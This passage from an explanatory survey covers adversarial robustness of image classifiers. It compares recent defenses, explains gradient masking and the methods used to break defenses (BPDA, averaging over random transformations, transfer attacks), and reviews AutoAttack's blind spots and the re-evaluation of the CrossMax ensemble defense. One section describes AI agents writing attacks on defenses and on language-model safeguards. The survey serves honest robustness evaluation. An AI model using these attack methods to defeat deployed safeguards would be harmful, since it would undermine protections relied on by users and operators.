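But Generalist's baseline was weak. The PGD baseline in *Robust Alignment* reached 50.96% robust accuracy on a slightly shallower network, with about the same standard accuracy. Compared with that baseline, Generalist's gain in robust accuracy shrinks from 6.8 points to about 2, while its gain in standard accuracy stays at about 3.5. On the smaller ResNet-18, Generalist's robust accuracy of 46.07% is slightly below *Robust Alignment*'s baseline of 46.74%, so only the gain in standard accuracy remains. Averaging weights during training also helps by itself, so the separate learners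 may not account for the whole improvement.

*Robust Alignment* starts from the finding that weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary barely affect robustness. The method of Wang and colleagues therefore attacks those images with a small fixed budget. It also adds a second term to the loss:

1. Make two randomly altered versions of a training image, for example by cropping and flipping it, and attack both.
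2. Blend the two attacked images, say 30% of one and 70% of the other.
3. Penalize the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same 30–70 blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

This encourages the network's output to change gradually as the input changes, instead of staying constant and then jumping at a boundary. On a ResNet-18, the method raised standard accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points. On a WideResNet-28-10, it raised standard accuracy by 0.05 points and robust accuracy by 0.8 points, but standard accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so only the robust gain is meaningful. The baselines came from the same code and the results are averages of three runs, which makes these small gains more believable than many larger ones.

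*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses are combined. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their average is close to zero and the network learns little. The method computes the cosine of the angle between them. If it is below a chosen threshold, the method adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial gradient that the cosine between their sum and the clean gradient equals the threshold. For two perpendicular gradients of equal length and a threshold of 0.8, this means adding 1.33 times the clean gradient. If the original cosine is above the threshold, the method uses the clean gradient alone.

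On a ResNet-18, reported standard accuracy rose from 82.39% to 86.59%, and reported accuracy under PGD rose from 47.03% to 74.42%. But the preprint, *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024), also reports only 35.17% accuracy under AutoAttack for the same model. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 reached 44% to 47% under AutoAttack in the other two papers. The published paper's main CIFAR-10 table has no AutoAttack results.

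Other numbers also suggest that the PGD test was too weak. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 32/255, accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.42% to 70.33%. In experiments by Amini and colleagues, a typical adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 49% to 12% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. The preprint rejects gradient masking as an explanation because the method also kept 73.44% accuracy against Square attack. But in that test a network with no adversarial training scored 70.30%, higher than the 68.08% of an adversarially trained one, so the result does not rule out gradient masking. Based on the AutoAttack results, the method raised standard accuracy and probably lowered robustness.

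### Combining a classifier with another model

A mixed classifier takes a weighted average of the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Suppose the robust network gets 60% of the weight. If it scores the right class more than two-thirds above every other class, it contributes more than 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4 to that class's lead, and the accurate network can contribute at most 0.4 against it. An attacker then gains nothing by fooling the accurate network. If the robust network gets a clean image wrong by a margin of 0.2, it contributes only 0.12 toward the wrong class, and the accurate network can correct the error if it is confident enough in the right class.

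Mixing works best if the robust network is more confident in its correct predictions than in its incorrect ones. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that robust networks tend to behave this way. Their method, *MixedNUTS*, transforms the robust network's scores to strengthen this pattern before mixing. Compared with the robust network alone, it raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.86 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points under attacks the researchers designed for the mixture. This is a favorable trade-off, but not a gain in both. The method needs no further training, but it requires running two networks on every image.

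*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to both classify and generate images. The method uses the network's class scores to measure how realistic an image is. During training, it alters unrelated images by gradient steps until the network scores them as realistic, then trains the network to score them lower than real photographs. After training, the same steps produce new images.

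Training a network to model what real images look like did not improve its classification in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 92.43% to 91.92%, while robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 stayed at about 75.7%. On CIFAR-100, standard accuracy fell by 6.4 points and robust accuracy by 1.8. In one ImageNet comparison, robust accuracy rose from 33.38% to 56.40%, but the baseline had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the test used ℓ2 attacks. The method adds the ability to generate good images with little loss of robustness.

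A third combination puts a detector and a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) sends inputs that look clean directly to the classifier and denoises suspicious ones first. Standard accuracy can then stay close to that of an undefended model. In an invented example, if the classifier is 95% accurate on clean images and 88% accurate on denoised ones, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of clean images, overall standard accuracy is 94.86%.

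The detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare a batch of inputs with a batch of known clean images. This statistic adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. It is near zero if both batches come from the same source. The denoiser is a network trained to make attacked images statistically similar to clean ones and correctly classifiable.

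An early version of the paper, *DDAD* (2025), offers a theoretical argument for why an attacker cannot easily get around this. For two classes, it proves that

error on attacked data ≤ error on clean data + d₁

where d₁ measures how far apart the distributions of clean and attacked data are. To escape detection the attacker must keep the distributions close, and by this inequality that limits the damage. But d₁ is a far stricter measure than the detector's. It can reach its maximum of 2 if attacked images never coincide exactly with clean ones, even when the detector sees hardly any difference, and the inequality says nothing once d₁ exceeds 1. An attacker therefore only has to fool the detector, not make d₁ small.

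Zhang and colleagues report gains in both accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against adaptive white-box attacks. Because the detector judges batches, its result also depends on how many attacked images a batch contains, which standard robust accuracy does not measure. *Robust Alignment* lists input denoising among the earlier defense types that mostly failed against adaptive attacks, so independent attempts to break this defense would be especially valuable.

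### The results side by side

Each row compares a method with the baseline in its own paper. The attack is AutoAttack in every row but one.

| Method and network | Baseline, standard / robust | Method, standard / robust | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network and dataset, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 93.68% / 73.71% | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 93.63% / 75.28% | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
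| Generalist, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32% / 46.11% | 91.03% / 52.91% | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Generalist, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 64.02% / 34.96% | 65.48% / 35.88% | ℓ∞, 4/255 |
| Robust Alignment, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Conflict-aware training, ResNet-18 (PGD) | 82.39% / 47.03% | 86.59% / 74.42% | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Joint generative training, WideResNet-34-10 | 92.43% / 75.73% | 91.92% / 75.75% | ℓ2, 0.5 |

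Generalist, Robust Alignment, and training a larger network on more data all raised both standard and robust accuracy over earlier robust models. The gain from data is the best supported, because several teams obtained it and it does not depend on any unusual component that could make an attack overestimate robustness. On ImageNet, Generalist gained about 1.5 points of standard accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy, which is probably a better guide to its value than its larger gain on CIFAR-10.

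None of these models matches an undefended one on standard accuracy. In Amini and colleagues' experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 94.36%, 5 points above Generalist's result on that architecture and nearly 11 above Robust Alignment's. Even the networks trained on the most data, which score 93.6% to 93.7%, misclassify about one unaltered image in 16, compared with one in 200 for the best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison.

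## Why does each new defense need an attack made for it?

Conflict-aware training seemed to improve robustness under PGD, but the gain disappeared under AutoAttack. Any claim that a defense improves both standard and robust accuracy therefore depends on how hard someone has tried to break the defense.

### Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Testing a model with more attacks can lower the estimate of its robust accuracy but never raise it. Suppose a tester attacks 10,000 images and the model still classifies 7,000 of them correctly, so its estimated robust accuracy is 70%. If a second attack then makes the model misclassify 1,000 of those 7,000 images, the estimate falls to 60%. The model's robust accuracy was never above 60%, and a third attack might show that it is even lower.

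The second attack can be weaker overall and still reveal new failures. If it fools the model on 1,000 images that the first attack missed, and on 1,500 of the 3,000 that the first attack already fooled it on, it leaves 75% of the 10,000 images correctly classified when run alone, compared with 70% for the first attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore recommend, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, taking the best attack for each image, which gives 60% accuracy here, instead of the best attack for the whole set, which gives 70%.

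Showing that a defense works means ruling out every possible attack, since a single successful one breaks it. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and for most networks nobody knows how far above the true value it is. Occasionally a proof provides a lower bound close to the measured figure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network for handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points.

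### Gradient masking and how attackers get around it

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when a defense makes that gradient useless, even if many adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense's design can cause this gradient masking: it can shatter the gradient, make it random, or make it vanish or explode.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defense contains a step without a usable slope. Suppose a defense rounds each color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. The attacker can get around this by running the image through the real defense, including the rounding, but calculating the gradient as if rounding had left the value unchanged. This gives PGD a direction, and with a budget of 8, the attacker can raise the value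 from 100 to 108, which rounds to 112.

Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It suits attacks on defenses that try to clean up an image before classifying it. The cleanup has to leave ordinary images almost unchanged to preserve standard accuracy, so treating it as if it did nothing is a good approximation.

Other defenses need a different substitute. Thermometer encoding turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, using an attack built for such codes. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. The attack was many times less effective when they also used the ramp to calculate the network's output, because they were then attacking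 a different network.

Random gradients come from defenses that alter the image or the network by chance at every use. One ImageNet defense resized each image to a random size and padded it at a random position, so a change that worked for one size might fail for the next. The standard answer is to average the gradient over m random draws t₁, …, t_m of the transformation, a technique called Expectation over Transformation:

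g = (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( f(tⱼ(x)), y )

The designers' own strongest attack had left the network correct on 32.8% of the images it originally classified correctly. They had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce the figure to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times it was tested.

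Attacks on random defenses often don't need to average over several draws at each step, because each step uses a new draw and a long attack averages over the randomness across its steps. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five random defenses with a single draw per step, adjusting only the number and size of the steps. The attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against the resizing defense, 200 gradient calculations worked as well as the 30,000 in the earlier attack.

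Stronger randomness gives more protection, but it also lowers standard accuracy unless the network learns to ignore it. If the network gives the same answer under every random change, the defense no longer does anything. Gao and colleagues proved this for a simple task in which the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The undefended classifier answers with the sign of the input. The defense first adds a random number with mean 1. If that number also has variance 1 and the attacker's budget is 0.5, their formulas give:

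| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random number added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, and by that measure the defense helps a little. Robust accuracy, which also counts the inputs that the classifier got wrong before any attack, falls by eight points when the random number is added. In this example, the defense lowers both standard and robust accuracy, and the majority vote only restores the undefended classifier.

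Gradients vanish or explode when a defense repeats a calculation many times. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to rebuild each image step by step into a more probable one. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this fell to 9% when Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the long calculation. For defenses of this kind, they also propose a change of variable in which the attacker searches only among images that the rebuilding step would leave unchanged, so the gradient never has to pass through that step.

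An overconfident network has vanishing gradients too, even if it contains no loop. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks toward zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. With two classes and scores of 3 and 1, the first class has a probability of 88%. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no label, but the probability is then within about 10⁻⁸⁷ of 1, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein solve this by changing the loss to a ratio:

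loss = −( z_y − largest other score ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Scores of 9, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, give a loss of −2/5 = −0.4. Scores of 900, 700 and 400 give the same value, so scaling all the scores together no longer changes the loss. The loss becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

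Masking often leaves visible signs. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion in any of these cases:

- A one-step attack works better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to gradients works better than one with access.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 100% success.

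Conflict-aware training, for example, lost little accuracy under PGD when the budget grew. The absence of these signs does not rule out masking.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that anyone could run a reasonably strong test without tuning it for each defense. It combines four attacks:

1. AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss. It begins with steps twice the size of the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point it has found.
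2. AutoPGD with a version of the ratio loss that pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary and also tries nine wrong classes.
4. Square attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries with random changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The attacks differ enough that one can work where another is useless, as these three CIFAR-10 networks show at budgets of about 8/255:

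| Accuracy under attack | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Network with very large scores | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| AutoPGD, ratio loss | 44.3% | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square attack | 53.1% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| All four together | 44.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% |
| Figure in the original paper | 47.0% | 43.2% | 52.4% |

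On the second network, the cross-entropy attack had almost no effect because standard accuracy was only 81.3%. The third network keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image then cause large jumps in the network's internal values, which ruins the gradient. Random search worked best on this network.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. But they present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack.

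### A network that AutoAttack rates far too highly

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, showed how badly AutoAttack can fail. They put a small denoising network in front of a classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser, using tiny updates and at most one pass through the data. The denoiser's output stayed almost identical to its input. Attacks that followed the gradient mostly failed, even though every part of the combined network had a gradient and the denoiser had a shortcut connection of the kind that designers add to keep gradients usable.

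They then built an ensemble of three such networks and used one of them at random for each query. Before adding the denoisers, they had adversarially trained the classifiers at a budget of 2/255. On 500 CIFAR-10 images and at a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| | No attack | Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | With Square attack added | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
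| Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The ensemble had 94.4% standard accuracy and an apparent 90.8% robust accuracy, which would have beaten every robust CIFAR-10 network described so far on both measures. Boytsov and colleagues then tested it with a simple adaptive attack. Because the denoiser changes images so little, they left it out, made adversarial images for the bare classifiers, and gave those images to the full ensemble. Robust accuracy fell to 18.2%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, and this figure is only an upper bound on the ensemble's true robustness.

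Square attack needs no gradients, so it exposed most of the problem in the single network. It failed against the ensemble, probably because it compares scores before and after each change, and those scores may come from different networks. Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Another random ensemble, with three different architectures and no denoisers, had 47% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the 52% its members averaged under PGD. The false result required both masked gradients and randomness, because each disabled the attacks that would have exposed the other.

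RobustBench does not accept random models, so this ensemble could not have entered its ranking. But researchers also run AutoAttack on their own, and when it detects randomness, it just prints an easily missed warning to use a version with only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues say in the journal version (2025) that their primary goal was to expose AutoAttack's weaknesses, and they did not present their ensemble as a defense.

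### Checking an attack with planted examples

An attack that fails leaves two explanations: the network is robust, or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate them by giving the attack a task that it ought to solve. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it:

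1. Take a test image and make many slightly altered copies well inside the perturbation budget, plus one or more copies at its edge.
2. Run them all through the defended network except for its last layer, and record the values that come out.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner copies from those at the edge. If it does so perfectly, every copy at the edge is a known adversarial example for the original image.
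4. Run the original attack on the modified network, and record whether it finds any adversarial example within the budget.
5. Let random guessing make about as many attempts. If it does nearly as well as the attack, the attack is poor or the task is too easy.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Since the rest of the network stays the same, anything in it that keeps the attack from finding adversarial examples should also do so in this test.

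Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, all of which turned out to be much weaker than first reported. Eleven of the evaluations failed. For one defense, the attack found planted examples for only 4% of the images because of a programming mistake. Batch normalization kept updating its statistics, so the network changed during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

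Another defense used a detector to reject suspicious images. Its designers reported 99% robust accuracy, but their attack ignored the detector. An attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together reduced the figure to below 12%. For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues add a reversed test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector can pass one of the two tests by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

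The two flawed evaluations that passed show the method's limits. In one, the attack moved inputs away from the network's prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted task cannot reveal this error because its predictions and true labels always agree. In the other, the task was so easy that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Passing is therefore necessary for a good attack but not sufficient. The method also assumes an ordinary last layer, so unusual designs need their own version.

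### Tailored attacks and new techniques

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven of the defenses depended on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks that broke six of those completely and one partially.

Researchers responded by testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers including one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had helped, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses that had passed peer review at leading conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. They picked defenses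 that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defenses in general, but they picked them before knowing the outcomes.

Many of the designers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense, without changing it to fit their own. Others maximized a loss whose highest value did not correspond to a misclassified image, so even a perfect search would have failed. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that tests with fixed attacks were also misleading for most of the language-model agent defenses it examined.

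An attack can be tailored to a defense without inventing a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses using only well-known tools, though no single strategy would have broken all of them. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had used, and were usually just gradient descent on a better loss. They tailored each attack by working out which part of the defense mattered, then choosing a loss and a search method to suit it.

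The later cases mostly support the view that known techniques are enough. Boytsov and colleagues relied on moving adversarial images from one network to another, a technique researchers had described a decade earlier. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed a bug and ran PGD for longer. Even BPDA, the main new technique of 2018, extended a gradient estimator from 2013.

Some evidence suggests that known attack techniques are not always enough. Gao and colleagues describe a defense with 25 kinds of random transformation that took three years and a complicated attack to break. The record of broken defenses is also biased, because it cannot include a defense that only an unknown technique could break. The known techniques are still clearly the place to start, and most designers who reported high robustness had not used them well. When skilled attackers use them well and fail, that is evidence of robustness,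 though weaker than a proof.

### Why adversarial training has held up

Athalye and colleagues attacked adversarial training but could not reduce its robustness below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Four years later, Zimmermann and colleagues judged that adversarial training and its variants were the only empirical defenses that had held up over time.

Adversarial training adds nothing to the network that could hide the gradient. It produces an ordinary classifier with different weights, which PGD can attack directly. It also attacks the current network at every update, so a weakness that PGD can find raises the training loss, and the next updates work against it. Most other defenses were attacked only after they were finished.

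Modest claims also helped defenses hold up. Mądry and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under attack in the version that Croce and Hein tested, and AutoAttack lowered this by three points. Several defenses with reported accuracies between 57% and 69% lost 23 to 40 points and ended up less accurate than Mądry's. The other defense that survived in 2018, a variant of adversarial training, had claimed only 16% at about half the usual perturbation budget.

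Adversarial training protects a network poorly if the attack used in training is weak. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had hidden the gradient from the training attack too, so the network was never trained on the examples that would have helped it most. Tramèr and colleagues found several other defenses that, when added to adversarial training, made the network less robust than adversarial training alone did.

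### Who will supply the attacks

A defense's designers are best placed to attack it, but they have little incentive to succeed. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, points out that someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which is hard to publish. At the time, each of the three leading machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, far more than the few reviewers with expertise in attacks could check. Outsiders get little credit for breaking a single defense, so they tend to break around ten in one paper, often years after the defenses appeared.

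AI agents could take over part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must write an attack. The defense counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its standard accuracy.

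In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), agents' success on exercises with tidy teaching code was a poor predictor of their success on defenses with real research code. The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were almost equal on the exercises, at 79% and 75%.

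Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. In the first version of the benchmark, the most successful agent on real defenses got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions it lacked. Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models, which are much better at programming, so 37% is probably too low for current agents.

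The benchmark's definition of "broken" also needs careful reading. It counts a defense with 86% standard accuracy and a correctly reported robust accuracy of 42% as broken, but not one whose robust accuracy falls from a claimed 80% to 45%. Attacks on some of the defenses had already been published, so the models might have seen them in training, although giving an agent the attack paper directly did not help it much.

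An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so even a modest success rate could be useful. Designers could run many attempts before publishing, and reviewers could ask for them. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That remains true of a fixed procedure such as AutoAttack, but an agent that reads a defense's code and writes an attack for it is adapting to the defense, though so far less reliably than an expert. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed new attack algorithms for language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that such automated search should become the minimum test for any defense.

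## What does one full round of defense and attack look like?

In August 2024, a new defense seemed to avoid most of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported 90.2% standard accuracy and about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training. Three months later, four researchers published an attack that appeared to cut the robust accuracy of a version of the defense to 4%. Fort then found that the attack had exceeded its own perturbation limit, and the corrected figure was about 11%.

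### Several copies and many layers

The classifier makes four copies of each CIFAR-10 image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, and resizes them all to the same size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and color. The network then processes the four copies together as one input with 12 color channels instead of 3. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the eye, which keep changing the image on the retina. An attacker's change to the image has to work despite the blurring, noise and shifts to fool the network.

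The defense also uses predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple linear classifier to each intermediate layer and attacked the network's final output. If the attack made the network label a dog as a car, only the last few layers also labeled it a car, and most earlier layers still labeled it a dog. Attacks on early or middle layers also had little effect on the other layers' predictions, which suggests that a vote among layers would be harder to fool than the final layer alone. But each of these attacks targeted a single layer, and an attacker who knows about the vote can target many at once.

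Averaging the layers' scores would be a risky way to hold the vote, because one fooled layer with a huge score could outweigh the rest. The defense instead uses a rule called CrossMax, inspired by Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. It works as follows:

1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all of its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
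3. Give each class the median of its scores. If the predictors are layers of one network, use a score near the top instead, such as the third highest.
4. Choose the class with the highest result.

In this invented example, an attacker has fooled one of three equally good predictors. Each arrow leads from the original score to the score after both subtractions:

| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
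| Predictor A | 5 → 0 | 2 → −3 | 0 → −2 |
| Predictor B | 4 → 0 | 1 → −3 | 1 → 0 |
| Predictor C (fooled) | 1 → −19 | 20 → 0 | 0 → −17 |
| Average of original scores | 3.3 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax result | 0 | −3 | −2 |

Averaging the scores gives "car" because of a single score of 20, while CrossMax gives "dog". Raising the 20 to 200 would not change the CrossMax result, so the attacker has to fool a second predictor.

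### Why the defense looked convincing

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from ResNet152, a large network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Robustness rose with each part they added. They tested it with the version of AutoAttack meant for random defenses, which runs two kinds of AutoPGD. Their results include accuracy figures for these component attacks as well as an overall figure:

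| Model | Standard accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Lowest component figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| With a vote among layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| Three such networks combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| The same, with brief adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |

The 71.88% would have ranked third on RobustBench, where adversarial training is standard among the leading models. The 78.13% would have beaten Bartoldson and colleagues' record of 73.71%. In a post that month, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort estimated a 100- to 1,000-fold saving in computation.

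These figures are uncertain. The robustness tests used 128 images, so 71.88% means 92 correct answers, with a margin of error of about eight points. The overall figures are also higher than those for the component attacks, which should not happen, because an image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. Randomness may explain this, since an image that fools the network once can be classified correctly when the network draws new noise.

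The attacked images seemed to be separate evidence of robustness. Changes made to an image to fool an ordinary network usually look like static, but Tsipras and colleagues had found that changes made to fool adversarially trained networks resemble the target class. This property is now called perceptually aligned gradients, and the new defense had it without adversarial training. At a budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. Attacks that started from a plain gray image also produced recognizable pictures.

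Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) had earlier given this some support by training networks on unaltered images with a penalty that pushed their gradients toward recognizable features of each class. These networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Recognizable changes also seemed to be evidence against gradient masking, because a gradient that can be used to draw a dinosaur clearly contains useful information.

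Fort and Lakshminarayanan also checked for masking. On a CIFAR-100 model with brief adversarial training, they replaced the last selection step of CrossMax with an average. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that accidental masking would have caused a more drastic fall. This check was weak because the random noise and the two subtractions remained and could still hinder an attack. Adversarial training had probably also given the model some real robustness.

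### The re-evaluation

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-examined the defense by training a model from its public code instead of testing the larger combination behind the 72% claim. The model's standard accuracy was 88.9%, and its accuracy under attack was 61.8% before they adapted the attack to the defense.

Two warning signs suggested that 61.8% was too high. First, the loss jumped up and down as the image changed slightly. A gradient describes only the slope at one point, so on such a spiky loss surface it is a poor guide to where the loss will be high a few steps away. Second, the pass rate on the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues was only 60%, while the test requires at least 95%.

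The design of the defense helps explain the spikes. New noise changes the loss even when the image stays the same. CrossMax also bases each class's result on a few scores, and a small change to the image can change which ones it selects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this switching as an advantage, because the attacker has to keep targeting a different predictor. But it also makes the gradient change abruptly, which is a form of gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues had defeated AutoAttack with a similar mixture of randomness and misleading gradients.

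Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the attack in steps, using standard techniques. Accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.0%, then to 32.6%, 27.5% and finally 11.3%. No single step accounted for half of the total fall, so a tester who stopped after one or two steps would have greatly overestimated the defense's robustness.

Averaging the gradient over many random draws counters the noise, and a transfer attack avoids the defense's misleading gradients by making the adversarial images on another model. The original test accounted for randomness, but AutoAttack does not include a method for choosing a substitute model suited to CrossMax.

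The final figure of 11.3% comes from 100 test images and ten runs. The small number of images alone gives it a margin of error of about six points, which is large compared with the figure itself but small compared with the 50-point fall in accuracy. A version of the attack based on AutoPGD left 13.8% accuracy, and using whichever of the two attacks worked better on each image left 10.9%.

### The error in the first attack

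The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, had put robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4%. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of every change, and got inconsistent results. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the cause was in the original attack's code.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept every color value within 8/255 of its starting image, but every round after the first started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. If a color value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, an attacker is allowed to raise it to 108 at most. The faulty attack could raise it to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third.

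When Fort ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. One attacked image had changed by 83/255 and was visibly damaged. Some images counted as successful attacks were therefore far outside the threat model, so the 4% did not measure robustness at 8/255.

Jie Zhang, the re-evaluation's first author, confirmed the error by email on December 10, 2024. Two days later Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologized on Bluesky (2024). He maintained that the transfer attack still showed significant gradient masking and that robustness on CIFAR was "at most in the 15% range". The corrected version of February 2025 reported 11.3%, consistent with his estimate. The error had exaggerated the attack's success, but correcting it restored only about seven of the 58 points that the first version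 had removed.

### How much robustness remains
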